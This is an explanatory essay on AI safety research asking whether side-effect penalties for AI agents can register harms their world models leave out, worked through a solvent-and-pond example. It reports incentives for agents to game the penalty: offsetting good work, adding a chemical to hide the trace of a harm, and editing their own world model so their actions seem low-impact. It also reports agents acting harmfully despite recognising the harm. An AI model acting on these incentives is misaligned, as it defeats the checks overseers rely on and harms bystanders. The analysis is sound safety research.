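# Whether side-effect penalties for AI agents can detect harms to things their world model does not represent

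## How a side-effect penalty uses a world model

A side-effect penalty, sometimes called an impact measure, is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score when its actions change the world beyond what its task requires. AI safety researchers developed these penalties because a designer can state a task in a few words but cannot list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it.

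*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to cure a particular person's cancer. The AI could satisfy this goal by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. The designer can forbid the AI to kill anyone, then forbid it to imprison anyone, but the list of prohibitions has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. The same problem arises with much weaker machines. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car whose makers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but it may still drive fast through a puddle and soak the people beside the road.

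Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the hope that penalizing change in general could avoid the need to list the variables that matter. Which variables matter depends heavily on human values and has no short answer, whereas "disturb fewer variables" might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

But the agent has to measure change, and it does so with a world model, its internal description of the world's states and of how actions change them. Every world model leaves things out, which Saisubramanian and colleagues think is inevitable in any complex real setting, whether people write the model by hand or a machine learns it. There are four views on whether a penalty on change can detect harm to something the model does not contain. One is that it cannot. Another is that a serious harm will disturb some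 of a very large number of coarse variables. A third is that the harm will appear as a loss of things the agent could otherwise have done. The fourth is that the missing information has to come from outside the model, for instance from people.

### States, models and cells

Suppose a robot's task is to empty a bucket of solvent. It can pour the solvent down the drain, carry it to a chemical store, or do nothing. The drain leads to a pond, where the solvent would kill the microbes. The robot's model has two variables, whether the bucket is full and what colour the pond is. It has no variable for the microbes because nobody thought of them.

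A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. The usual mathematical framework for such problems is the Markov decision process. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write it as a tuple (S, A, r, p, γ): sets of states S and actions A, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

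In that definition the agent is given the state. A real agent has to work out the state from camera images, log files or emails. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes this step in its definition of a world model. The model turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state. For each action the agent might take, it then gives probabilities for the next internal state, the next observation, the reward and any safety cost. The internal state does not have to match the physical one. According to the survey, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs in order to choose a safe action.

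The relation between the world and the model can be described as a function, the *abstraction map* φ, which sends each true state (the complete condition of the world, including whatever the model omits) to the model state that represents it. There are far more true states than model states, so φ sends many true states to the same model state. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) sets up such a map for an agent that learns to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The agent represents a road with an ambulance behind the car and the same road without one as a single state. It therefore drives on when it should pull over, and more practice in that simulator won't correct the mistake.

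A *cell* is a set of true states that φ maps to the same model state. For the robot, "bucket empty, pond clear, microbes alive" and "bucket empty, pond clear, microbes dead" are in the same cell. Storing the solvent leads to the first state, and pouring it leads to the second. A *hidden harm* is a harmful change between true states in the same cell, such as the death of the microbes. A hidden harm can later change a variable that the model represents, and this later change is called a *trace* of the harm. For example, dead microbes sometimes turn the pond green, and the model has a variable for the pond's colour.

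A usable side-effect penalty needs φ because it has to ignore some physical differences. Every action, including inaction, changes the arrangement of particles across the whole of the future, so a penalty on exact physical difference would be enormous for everything the agent could do. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore deliberately group possible worlds into cells, treating two worlds as equivalent if a chosen set of variables takes the same values in both. In their example, it matters little if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. It remains an open question whether the penalty ignores only differences that don't matter.

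Some agents built on language models also use abstraction maps. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a learned φ, usually a structured program, that keeps a running record of the state and passes it to the part of the agent that chooses actions. The researchers hid one group of fields in this record at a time. Task success fell for seven of the eight groups, and it fell most when they hid the agent's progress, its recent observations or its memory of where it had already searched. This test measures how much each group helps with the task, so hiding a field that served only to protect a bystander would have made no difference.

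### The penalty and its baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein give the general form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the penalty for changing the world, and the weight μ sets how much the penalty counts against the task score. They put an upper bound on u but not on R, so that no task score can outweigh the penalty for an enormous effect. Krakovna and colleagues apply the same idea at every time step, subtracting a weighted penalty from each reward.

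The weight also separates the effects a task needs from those it does not, since R itself does not distinguish them. Suppose a robot must cross a room and a vase stands in the shortest path. Going around the vase takes only slightly longer, so a moderate penalty is enough to save it. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs, so the reward for the omelette must be large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

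The designer specifies R by choosing a *baseline*, the course of events with which the agent's effects are compared, and a *deviation measure*, the rule that turns the difference into a number.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It works badly where things change on their own, because the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing those changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the penalty led the agent to knock the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports a similar result in SafeLife, a set of test environments for side effects. In levels where new patterns appear at random, the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy them, since that brought the level closer to its original layout.

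The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which nobody ever manages to switch the AI on. With this baseline, the agent no longer gains by preventing changes in the world, but it can gain by undoing its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, an agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the penalty counts an intact vase as a side effect, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

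The stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that one step. This removes the agent's incentive to offset, but the agent has to simulate both options forward in its world model to catch delayed effects. Doing nothing can also be harmful. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car about to enter a bend, which could leave the road if it did nothing.

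In the pond example, all three baselines are the same because nothing changes unless the robot acts, and it acts once. In each baseline, the bucket is full, the pond is clear and the microbes are alive.

The simplest deviation measure counts the variables that differ or adds up the differences. *Relative reachability* measures how much harder other states have become to reach, and an *attainable utility* penalty measures changes in how well the agent could do at other goals.

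Whichever baseline and measure the designer picks, the calculation uses the world model. Inaction baselines describe events that never happen, so the agent can only predict them, and Naiff and Goel therefore list a prediction model as a third ingredient alongside the baseline and the measure. In Arbital's formulation, the distance between two outcomes is a distance within whichever model the AI is using, whether of atoms, quarks or chess moves. Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known issue of their proposal that the AI itself calculates the penalty R, using its own probability estimates. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an online forum post, says that utility functions in general take variables in a world model as inputs, not states of the world, and that some people's world models include ghosts. A side-effect penalty could likewise penalize an agent for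 upsetting a ghost. It could also fail to penalize the agent for killing microbes, because two outcomes that the model does not distinguish give the calculation the same input.

### Five ways to leave something out

People say that a model "leaves out" the microbes in at least five situations, and a side-effect penalty fares differently in each.

The variable may be *absent*, which is the robot's actual situation. No variable in its model refers to the microbes or to anything that includes them, so their death alone never changes the model's state.

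Or the model may have *merged* the variable into a coarser one. Suppose it tracks the total mass of living matter in the pond to the nearest tonne. The microbes can then die without changing the model if algae replace the lost mass or if the loss is too small to alter the figure. A larger loss would alter it, so merging hides only some harms to the microbes. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor after mistaking it for dust. If the machine's only category for loose matter on a floor was dirt, its model could not distinguish hair from dust.

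In the next case, the robot's model has a variable for the microbes, but the robot has no microscope to observe them. φ correctly maps live and dead microbes to different model states, but the robot cannot reliably estimate which state it is in, so it acts on an assumed value. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a method for inferring such assumptions from an agent's behaviour. In a grid containing one object, either green or red, the method could infer both that an agent did not observe colour and that it probably assumed the object was green.

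A penalty can still work without the microscope, because R depends on predictions. If the model includes the fact that solvent kills microbes, the robot is penalized for pouring it even if no one ever checks the pond. Sometimes the agent could also discover the harm by looking. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate ordinary software through its screens. When the email that revealed the harm was not on the agents' path, they opened it in 0% of runs in one set and took the harmful action in 98.7%. In another set, they opened it in 6% of runs and took the harmful action in 92.7%. The agent opened the email in nine runs and stopped in eight of them. The agents could evidently represent the harm, but in most runs they had not opened the email that revealed it.

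The robot may also misread the microbes. Its microscope image may be a week old, or its software may mistake dead microbes for live ones. Wang and colleagues distinguish an out-of-date sensor reading, which is an error in the data, from a correct reading that the agent misinterprets, which is an error in its estimate of the state. Better instruments or better inference would fix these errors without changing φ.

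Finally, the model may represent the microbes accurately while the objective gives them no weight. Saisubramanian and colleagues imagine a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are unwelcome. People invented side-effect penalties for this case. R penalizes changes to every represented variable that the designers have not exempted, whether or not anyone identified it as important.

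Evidence from language-model agents suggests that weight is a problem of its own. In most of the failures in *SEAM*, the agents reached the page with the decisive fact and recognised the harm, but recognising it did not reliably change what they did. Explicit penalties for such agents seem to be uncommon; *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly examined side effects at evaluation time. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) is an exception. Its agents do favours for one another that can damage an absent team. Penalising damaging favours cut the rate of harm among favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from helping less. But the experimenters supplied the missing weight by deciding beforehand which harm to penalise, so the result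 is no evidence that a penalty can find a harm nobody has described.

Only the absent variable and the merged one produce hidden harms in the sense defined above, because they are the only cases where φ maps the harmed and unharmed worlds to the same model state. The survey by Wang and colleagues groups cases differently, using "state aliasing" for poor observations, over-compressed states and badly used history together. That is reasonable for someone tracing an accident, since all three can lead to the same wrong action. The difference matters more for a penalty, because R can respond to unobserved and misread variables once the agent's information improves, and an unweighted variable only needs a weight.

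The boundary between what a model represents and what it leaves out is less clear in a learned system than in a hand-written model with named variables. A system that learns its internal state from observations will presumably not represent something that never affected its observations during training.

### The pond in numbers

The robot gets 10 points for emptying the bucket. It loses 1 point for the time and effort of pouring the solvent down the drain, or 3 points for carrying it to the store, so the task scores are 9 and 7. Doing nothing scores 0. Pouring is certain to kill the microbes, and if they die, the pond turns green with probability 0.3.

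Let R be the expected number of represented variables, apart from the bucket, that differ from the baseline. The bucket is exempt because emptying it is the task. The only other represented variable is the pond's colour, so R is the model's probability that the colour will change. If the model predicts no change of colour whatever the robot does, R is zero for every action.

| Action | Task score u | R according to the model | Total u − μR |
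|---|---|---|---|
| Pour down the drain | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Carry to the store | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is zero for both actions, so pouring scores 9 and storing scores 7. The robot therefore pours, however large the penalty weight μ is.

Dropping the exemption for the bucket would not help either. Pouring and storing both empty it, so the penalty would lower both scores by μ, to 9 − μ and 7 − μ, and pouring would still be ahead by 2. Once μ passes 9, the robot would prefer to do nothing, so the pond would be protected only because the task was not done.

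Armstrong and Levinstein consider tuning the penalty by starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They doubt that this is safe, because the step from no action to dangerous action might be abrupt. With the bucket exempt from the penalty, the robot does not even have a setting at which it does nothing. It pours at every value of μ, and to a designer watching the penalty term it appears to have no side effects.

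The table contains zeros because the model has no variable for the microbes and no rule linking the drain to the pond's colour. A model can lack a rule for how things change even when it has every relevant variable. Software agents have gaps of this second kind too. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes an agent whose tools do not report all their side effects, and a component that stores rules about those effects once the system has verified them. Removing this component did more damage than removing any other component tested, and the agent was again unaware of the effects its tools did not report. For the robot, the equivalent rule would be that pouring solvent down the drain can turn the pond green. It could learn that rule from the pond's colour alone, without a variable for the microbes.

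## The argument that a penalty cannot register what its model leaves out

In the pond example, the robot pours the solvent at every value of μ because the penalty calculation gets the same input for pouring as for storing. Any penalty that an agent calculates from its model's forecast has the same limitation, and the proof takes one line.

### The equal-penalty result

Call a course of action a *plan*. For each plan, the model produces a forecast F(plan), which gives a probability to every sequence of model states that could follow. The penalty compares this forecast with the forecast for the baseline:

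R(plan) = D(F(plan), F(baseline))

If F(A) = F(B) for two plans A and B, then R(A) = R(B), because the deviation measure D is a function and receives the same two inputs in both cases.

The proof doesn't depend on the plans' true consequences. If plan A kills the microbes and plan B spares them, but the model forecasts a clear pond for both, the penalties are equal. Raising the weight doesn't help, because μR is the same for both plans and cancels. Only the difference in task scores, u(A) − u(B), remains, so the agent takes whichever plan does the task better. Both plans may get a large penalty if they also knock down a fence that the model represents, but that penalty still doesn't favour the plan that spares the microbes.

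The proof holds for any choice of D. Naiff and Goel write one family of measures as a distance between a list of features for the outcome and a list for the baseline. One such distance is the expected size of the largest difference in any single feature. If the microbes' death leaves the forecast for every feature unchanged, the distance is unchanged too.

The argument also applies to relative reachability, which measures how hard it has become to reach other states. Those states are states in the agent's model, and the agent uses the model's transition probabilities to calculate how hard they are to reach. If pouring and storing lead to the same model state, every state is as easy to reach after one as after the other. The measure does not include the reachability of "pond with live microbes" because the model has no such state. The same is true of attainable utility if the agent uses its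 model to calculate how well it could do at other goals.

The result has one premise, that R depends only on the forecast. It does not apply if a designer gives R another input, such as a person's report on the pond.

### Merging states and comparing probabilities

In the extreme case, a model's forecasts for two plans are identical, but often the model erases only part of the difference between them. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits how much can remain. Under this theorem, applying the same map to two probability distributions never increases the distance between them. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) gives the theorem for all f-divergences, which measure distance using a convex function f of the ratio between two probabilities. *Bounds on the privacy amplification of arbitrary channels* (2025) notes that it also holds for the related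 Rényi divergence.

The abstraction map φ is a map of the required kind. Let P be the distribution over true states that follows from a plan and Q the distribution that follows from the baseline. Write φP and φQ for the same distributions after φ has merged the states in each cell. Then:

D(φP, φQ) ≤ D(P, Q)

The proof is easy for total variation, an f-divergence equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Merging the states in a cell adds their differences before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative differences in the same cell can then cancel, so merging can reduce the total but cannot increase it.

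In the pond example, the microbes live and the water stays clear with probability 1 under the baseline. Pouring kills the microbes, and the water is then clear with probability 0.7 and green with probability 0.3. The total variation distance between the true distributions is ½(1 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 1, the largest possible value. If the model leaves out the microbes, the probability of clear water is 1 under the baseline and 0.7 after pouring, so the distance falls to ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0.7 smaller because the model treats clear water with live microbes and clear water with dead microbes as the same outcome.

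The inequality holds for fewer distance measures than the equal-penalty result does. Suppose one plan leads to state 1 or 2 and another leads to state 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities is 1. If the model merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the distance rises to about 1.41. Even with this measure, two plans get the same penalty if their forecasts are the same after merging.

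The inequality also assumes that the model is accurate about everything it represents. The robot's model in the earlier example was not, since it gave the pond no chance of turning green when the true chance was 0.3. Merging reduced the total variation from 1 to 0.3, and a missing rule reduced it from 0.3 to 0. Inaccuracy can also increase a penalty, if the model predicts changes that will not happen.

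### Harms that leave a trace

A model that doesn't represent a harm may still predict different outcomes for actions that cause it and actions that avoid it. The death of the microbes may turn the pond green, and if the model predicts this, pouring and storing get different penalties. So the strength of the argument depends on which of three situations the agent is in.

- **No trace.** The harm never changes a represented variable. Even a model that is right about everything it represents makes the same forecast for the harmful plan and the harmless one.
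- **A trace the model fails to predict.** The pond does turn green, but the model has no rule connecting the drain with the colour. The forecasts are equal because the model is wrong, and experience could correct it.
- **A predicted trace.** The forecasts differ, and the penalty responds to the harm through its later effect.

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) discuss planning systems, which search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They draw a related distinction between a model that has no vocabulary for a side effect and a model whose rules wrongly make the side effect impossible. They point out that with the wrong rules, even a goal that explicitly forbids the effect may fail to prevent it, because a plan can satisfy the goal in the model and still cause the effect in the world. The model used by the robot that pours at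 every μ has both defects.

How much a predicted trace helps depends on the penalty it adds. Storing the solvent scores 7 and changes nothing outside the bucket, so its total is 7 at every μ. Pouring it scores 9 minus the penalty.

| What the model predicts about pouring | R for pouring | Total for pouring | The robot stores the solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change of colour | 0 | 9 | at no μ |
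| A 0.3 chance that the pond turns green | 0.3 | 9 − 0.3μ | if μ > 6.67 |
| Dead microbes, and a 0.3 chance of green | 1.3 | 9 − 1.3μ | if μ > 1.54 |

Each threshold is the 2 points that the robot gains by pouring, divided by the extra penalty for pouring, so μ must be larger when pouring has less effect on the variables the robot's model represents. If the pond turned green only once in a hundred times, μ would have to exceed 200. But the same μ applies to everything else the robot might change. With μ at 200, the robot would skip a 10-point task that had more than a 5% chance of altering one other represented variable.

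A penalty on a trace also gives the agent a reason to remove the trace. Suppose that for one more point of effort the robot can add a chemical that stops algae from growing. The task score is then 8 and the pond stays clear. If the model represents only the colour, R is zero and the total is 8, which is higher than the total for storing at every μ. Above μ = 3.33, the robot pours in both chemicals and the microbes die. It doesn't use the store at any weight. If the model represents the microbes, adding the second chemical still incurs a penalty of 1, and the robot stores the solvent once μ exceeds 1.54.

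Naiff and Goel are more hopeful about indirect evidence. They suggest that a feature nobody cares about can stand in for one that people do care about, as long as a significant change in the stand-in always comes with a change in the feature that matters. In their example, people would regard the moon's disappearance as a large impact because of its knock-on effects, even if they didn't care about the moon itself. This condition prevents false alarms, but detecting a harm requires the converse, that a change in what matters always shows up in the stand-in. The pond's colour meets only the first condition, because the water turns green only when the microbes have died, but does so in just three out of ten such cases.

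### Incomplete models in the side-effects literature

Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute side effects to models and objectives that leave out parts of the environment that the agent's actions affect. They stress that side effects can occur even when the objective is a good one. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed to avoid obstacles, stopped for gulls standing in the street. That objective was the intended one, but the cars' software lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds into moving, which developers later added.

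"Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems" classifies side effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, whether the effect is certain or only probable, observability, and whether the effect stops the agent from finishing its task. A side effect can be fully observable, partially observable or unobserved, depending on the agent's sensors and on how it represents states. The paper also records which side effects each of ten published methods can handle. Under observability, it lists relative reachability as handling "observable" side effects.

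In the preprint of their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues marked the original attainable-utility method as indifferent to observability, but in the journal version they marked it as limited to observable effects. The journal entry fits the text of both versions better, because in both they explain that such methods assume a state representation good enough to calculate the deviations. The methods therefore do not directly apply where the representation does not match the environment.

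The equal-penalty result depends on whether the forecast changes, which is not quite the same as whether the side effect is observable. A robot with a variable for microbes but no microscope can still forecast their death. The category of unobserved side effects covers both this robot and one with no variable for microbes, although a penalty can work only for the first.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, argues that earlier methods assume the agent's state contains every feature it needs to learn to avoid side effects, when in practice it may contain only the features relevant to the task. A robot pushing a box can dirty a rug because nobody thought to include the effect on rugs. The paper's remedy is for people to rearrange the surroundings so that the agent can do its task without causing such damage, which its state still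 does not represent.

Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as a change in the real world that the goal did not call for, so a plan can have side effects that its model fails to predict. One way to limit side effects is to choose the plan that changes the fewest *fluents*, which are the facts in a planning model that actions can change. In a test of this and other approaches, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. The planner could account for the oil because the researchers had given its model a fluent for contamination on each square and rules for the consequences. A planner that counted changed fluents in a model without oil would have rated the leaking truck as harmless.

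Naiff and Goel go furthest in treating this as a separate problem, which they call the *world model problem* and consider as important as choosing a baseline and an impact measure. They ask what happens to the penalty when the model changes over time, and warn that an agent has an incentive to alter its own model until its actions appear to have little impact. They call the low-impact literature on both issues "lacking".

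By the data-processing inequality, deleting a variable from the world model can lower the penalty but never raise it, provided that the penalty is an f-divergence and the model is accurate about what it represents. An agent that needs the variable for its task would do worse at the task without it. But a robot does not need to represent the microbes to empty the bucket, so if it started with a variable for them, it could delete that variable and possibly reduce its penalty without lowering its task score.

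Naiff and Goel propose restating the problem for a partially observed world. The standard framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which each true state produces an observation and the agent receives only the observation. In their version, the agent doesn't know the true transition function T. It has an imperfect model T̃, which gives probabilities for the next observation based on the observations so far and an action. An impact measure d then compares two histories of observations and returns a number. Naiff and Goel leave open whether an agent could learn d from human data, how a wrongly specified d would behave, and how an agent could get around it.

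The equal-penalty result carries over to this setting, with predicted observations in place of predicted model states. If two plans lead to the same predicted observations, d cannot distinguish them. This is true even if T̃ is perfect, because a harm that never affects an observation does not change the forecast. The restatement is stricter than the pond example needs. If the model had an internal variable for microbes, a penalty on model states could count their death even if no one ever observed it, but a measure defined only on observations would ignore that variable.

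### Penalizing uncertainty instead

A natural reply is that the agent could penalize changes in its uncertainty instead of changes in its predicted state. People often act this way, as when someone leaves the lid on a drum because they don't know what is in it.

The reply works for things the model represents. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, describe a robot that clears a table by throwing the items over its shoulder and so no longer knows exactly where they are. A penalty on lost knowledge would apply here because the robot has a variable for each item's position. They also simulated a kitchen in which a robot's reward included how well a person with a limited view would fare there afterwards. One shortcut knocked over a wet-floor sign, and the person, seeing no sign, slipped, for a loss of 10 points. With the extra term in its reward, the robot took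 a detour and lost 2 points. But the robot could observe the whole kitchen, and the researchers had written the person's possible policies by hand, so the robot's calculation already included the danger.

In the pond example, the robot cannot become less certain about the microbes because it has no variable for them. If it measures its uncertainty from the forecast, for instance by how widely the probabilities are spread, the equal-penalty result still applies because that uncertainty is a function of the forecast. A penalty on uncertainty alone can also fail when the forecast is right. If pouring were certain to turn the pond green, the forecast would contain no uncertainty and the penalty would be zero.

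Economists have studied the difference between being uncertain about a possibility and being unaware of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know.

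They propose three conditions on being unaware of an event E. An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E. An agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular. An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. Standard models of knowledge list a set of possible states and usually assume that an agent knows whatever is true in all of them. These assumptions contradict each other if the agent is unaware of anything:

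1. Suppose that the agent is unaware of E. It is then unaware of its own unawareness of E.
2. By the first condition, it does not know that it does not know of this unawareness.
3. By the second condition, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of E" is true in every state. So the agent knows it, which contradicts step 2.

An agent that satisfies all of these assumptions therefore cannot be unaware of any event. Dekel and colleagues allow that someone may plausibly know that he is unaware of something without knowing which event it is.

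*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) disputes the conclusion. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces can model at least two of them. This objection concerns how an outside analyst may describe an unaware agent. It does little to support the uncertainty reply, because the analyst's list of states can include the microbes even when the robot's list does not.

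An agent might still suspect that its model is incomplete. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) describes a decision maker who realizes there are actions and states she does not know of. The framework gives her a special "explore" action but does not list what she might discover. A penalty could apply this idea by adding to R the agent's probability that a plan will change something outside the model. If the robot assigns 5% to both pouring and storing, the additions cancel. If it assigns 15% to pouring and 5% to storing, it stores the solvent once μ exceeds 20.

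The difference between 15% and 5% most likely comes from unfamiliarity. Krakovna and colleagues discuss inverse reward design, in which an agent considers many reward functions that all fit its training. This helps it avoid some side effects when it meets a state that training did not include. A robot that had often used the store and never the drain might avoid the drain for a similar reason. But it would be just as likely to avoid a new, harmless shelf. And if it used the drain a hundred times and detected no harm, it would presumably become less likely to avoid it, even though the solvent had killed microbes every time.

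Engineers often estimate a system's ignorance by training several models, called an *ensemble*, and measuring how much their predictions disagree. This method can't detect a mistake that all the models share. *Position* (2025) argues that such estimates are fundamentally incomplete. In its running example, the ensemble's average prediction was systematically wrong, yet the estimated ignorance was low and the error was counted as noise in the data, even though the actual noise was close to zero.

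*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) qualifies this pessimism. It divides a language model's reducible error into a visible part, which shows up as disagreement within an ensemble, and an invisible part, which does not. Both shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster, so ensembles capture a growing share of the error. Ensembles may therefore help with traces that a single model fails to predict. If five models of the pond disagreed about whether solvent would turn it green, a penalty on their disagreement could make the robot use the store even though its best single forecast was clear water. However, the study measures error in predicting data, and a harm that leaves no mark on the data adds nothing to either part. Five models trained only on buckets and pond colours would all correctly forecast clear water even if microbes died without a trace.

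## The argument that many coarse variables will reveal a hidden harm

The robot's model of the pond has two variables, so a harm can easily leave both unchanged. A harm would be much less likely to leave a billion varied variables unchanged, even if none of them referred to microbes. If the harm changes just one of them and the agent predicts this, its forecasts for the harmful and harmless plans differ, and so can the penalties.

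Stuart Armstrong proposed a penalty of this kind in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), an online forum post. In his example, a superintelligent "master" AI's only action is to write the program for a second AI, the "disciple". The disciple then makes paperclips in an open factory, and the master gains nothing from any clips beyond the first thousand. The program travels along a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it, so the master can forecast the world with and without the disciple.

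The master can't compare these forecasts one fully described world at a time, because every such world either contains the disciple or doesn't, so its probability is close to zero in one forecast or the other. Armstrong proposes grouping worlds that agree on a huge set of measurements, such as every country's GDP, the volume of sewage pumped through each city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. He acknowledges that the grouping might separate worlds that people consider virtually identical, or put together worlds that people would find very different, and this second error hides harms.

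Three years later, Armstrong and Levinstein turned the idea into a formula under the heading "twenty billion questions". Their variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or billions of variables. These should be as broad and diverse as possible, so that the AI cannot gain great power without disrupting some of them.

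### The world vector and its cells

Let X be the event that the signal switching on the AI gets through, and ¬X the event that something blocks it. For any world w, the *world vector* V_w is the list of values that the chosen variables take in w, with continuous quantities such as air pressure divided into ranges. Two worlds belong to the same cell if their vectors are identical. The penalty is then:

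R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

For each cell, the AI estimates the probability that the world will end up there if the AI is on, and the probability if it is off. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities in any cell.

Armstrong deliberately uses whole vectors because an average over all the variables would make a single warning sign negligible. In the discussion under his 2012 post, he likens averaging to a guard reporting that no camera shows an intruder, except for camera 5, which is broken for some reason. If two worlds match in share prices, air pressure and sewage but differ in the amount of metal in the upper atmosphere, he wants the penalty to treat them as completely different.

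The case for a long list of variables rests partly on how many cells it defines. Three hundred yes-or-no variables already define about 10^90. Armstrong and Levinstein expect each added variable to make it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that the penalty misses, because the plan has to satisfy every constraint at once. If, for illustration, each variable had an independent one-in-a-million chance of responding to a particular harm, the chance that none of a billion variables responded would be about e^−1000, which is effectively zero.

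The variables only define the cells, and the AI makes its best estimate of R from what it knows, so nobody has to measure them. The designers could use air pressure in Dhaka as a variable without having a barometer there. The variables don't need exact definitions either. The designers could define the Shanghai closing figures as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry nothing, or noise. Armstrong and Levinstein think this shouldn't matter, because the definition still groups worlds by what the wire carries, whether the AI is on or off. This is an advantage over methods that require a correct definition of human welfare.

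But the AI does have to represent the variables and predict how its plans will affect them. Even with a billion variables, if its model has no rule connecting the drain to any of them, it will make the same forecasts for pouring the solvent down the drain as for storing it. The proposal is therefore consistent with the equal-penalty result, and it depends on harms having other effects that the model does predict.

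### Testing the formula

Suppose that with the AI off, the future is equally likely to fall in any of K cells, and that with the AI on, it is equally likely to fall in any of K different cells. The forecasts share no cells, so the AI has changed the world as much as the variables can represent. Yet each cell has probability 1/K in one forecast and 0 in the other, so R is only 1/K. With a million cells on each side, R is one in a million, while total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

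R does detect a future concentrated in one cell, meaning one combination of values. If the AI makes that combination certain, and it had a probability of at most 1/K without the AI, R is at least 1 − 1/K.

In general, R cannot exceed the probability of the most likely cell in either forecast. That probability falls as the list gets longer, unless the added variables are predictable. The pond example shows how quickly it can fall. Suppose the robot's model correctly gives the pond a 0.3 chance of turning green after pouring, and the designers add unrelated yes-or-no variables, such as whether a certain share price rises tomorrow. Each is independent of the others, equally likely to be yes or no, and unaffected by the robot. Before the penalty, pouring still scores 2 points more than storing.

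| Unrelated variables added | R for pouring (largest cell difference) | μ above which the robot stores the solvent | Total variation for pouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 6.67 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.00029 | about 6,800 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.00000029 | about 7 million | 0.3 |

Adding ten variables splits "pond clear" into 1,024 cells and divides the difference of 0.3 equally among them. With a billion such variables, R would be too small to matter at any practical weight. So if the variables are hard to predict, adding more of them weakens this version of the penalty.

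The designers could raise μ to compensate, but a single weight won't suit every kind of change. With ten unrelated variables, a plan that fixed all ten share prices in a known pattern would get an R of about 1, over three thousand times the R for pouring. The formula mainly penalizes making the future predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein expect a powerful, unconstrained AI to produce a highly optimized future, but circus ticket prices could still be unpredictable in a future optimized for paperclips.

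Their safeguard against enormous effects also fails, because it requires R to have no upper limit, but a difference between two probabilities never exceeds 1. An AI that moved the future into K entirely different cells would lose only μ/K points, which could easily be less than the task is worth when K is large.

This is an easily repaired fault in one formula. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could work as well. *The mathematics of reduced impact* had suggested integrating the differences over all the cells, which gives twice the total variation distance and does not shrink when someone adds unrelated variables.

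Naiff and Goel's version of the measure, the expected largest difference in any one variable, can have the opposite fault. If the agent draws the two outcomes independently from its forecasts, at least one of ten share prices will differ with probability 1,023/1,024, even when the agent has changed nothing. The measure would then be close to its maximum for every plan. The agent can avoid this by using the same random events in both simulations, so that only its own influence produces a difference.

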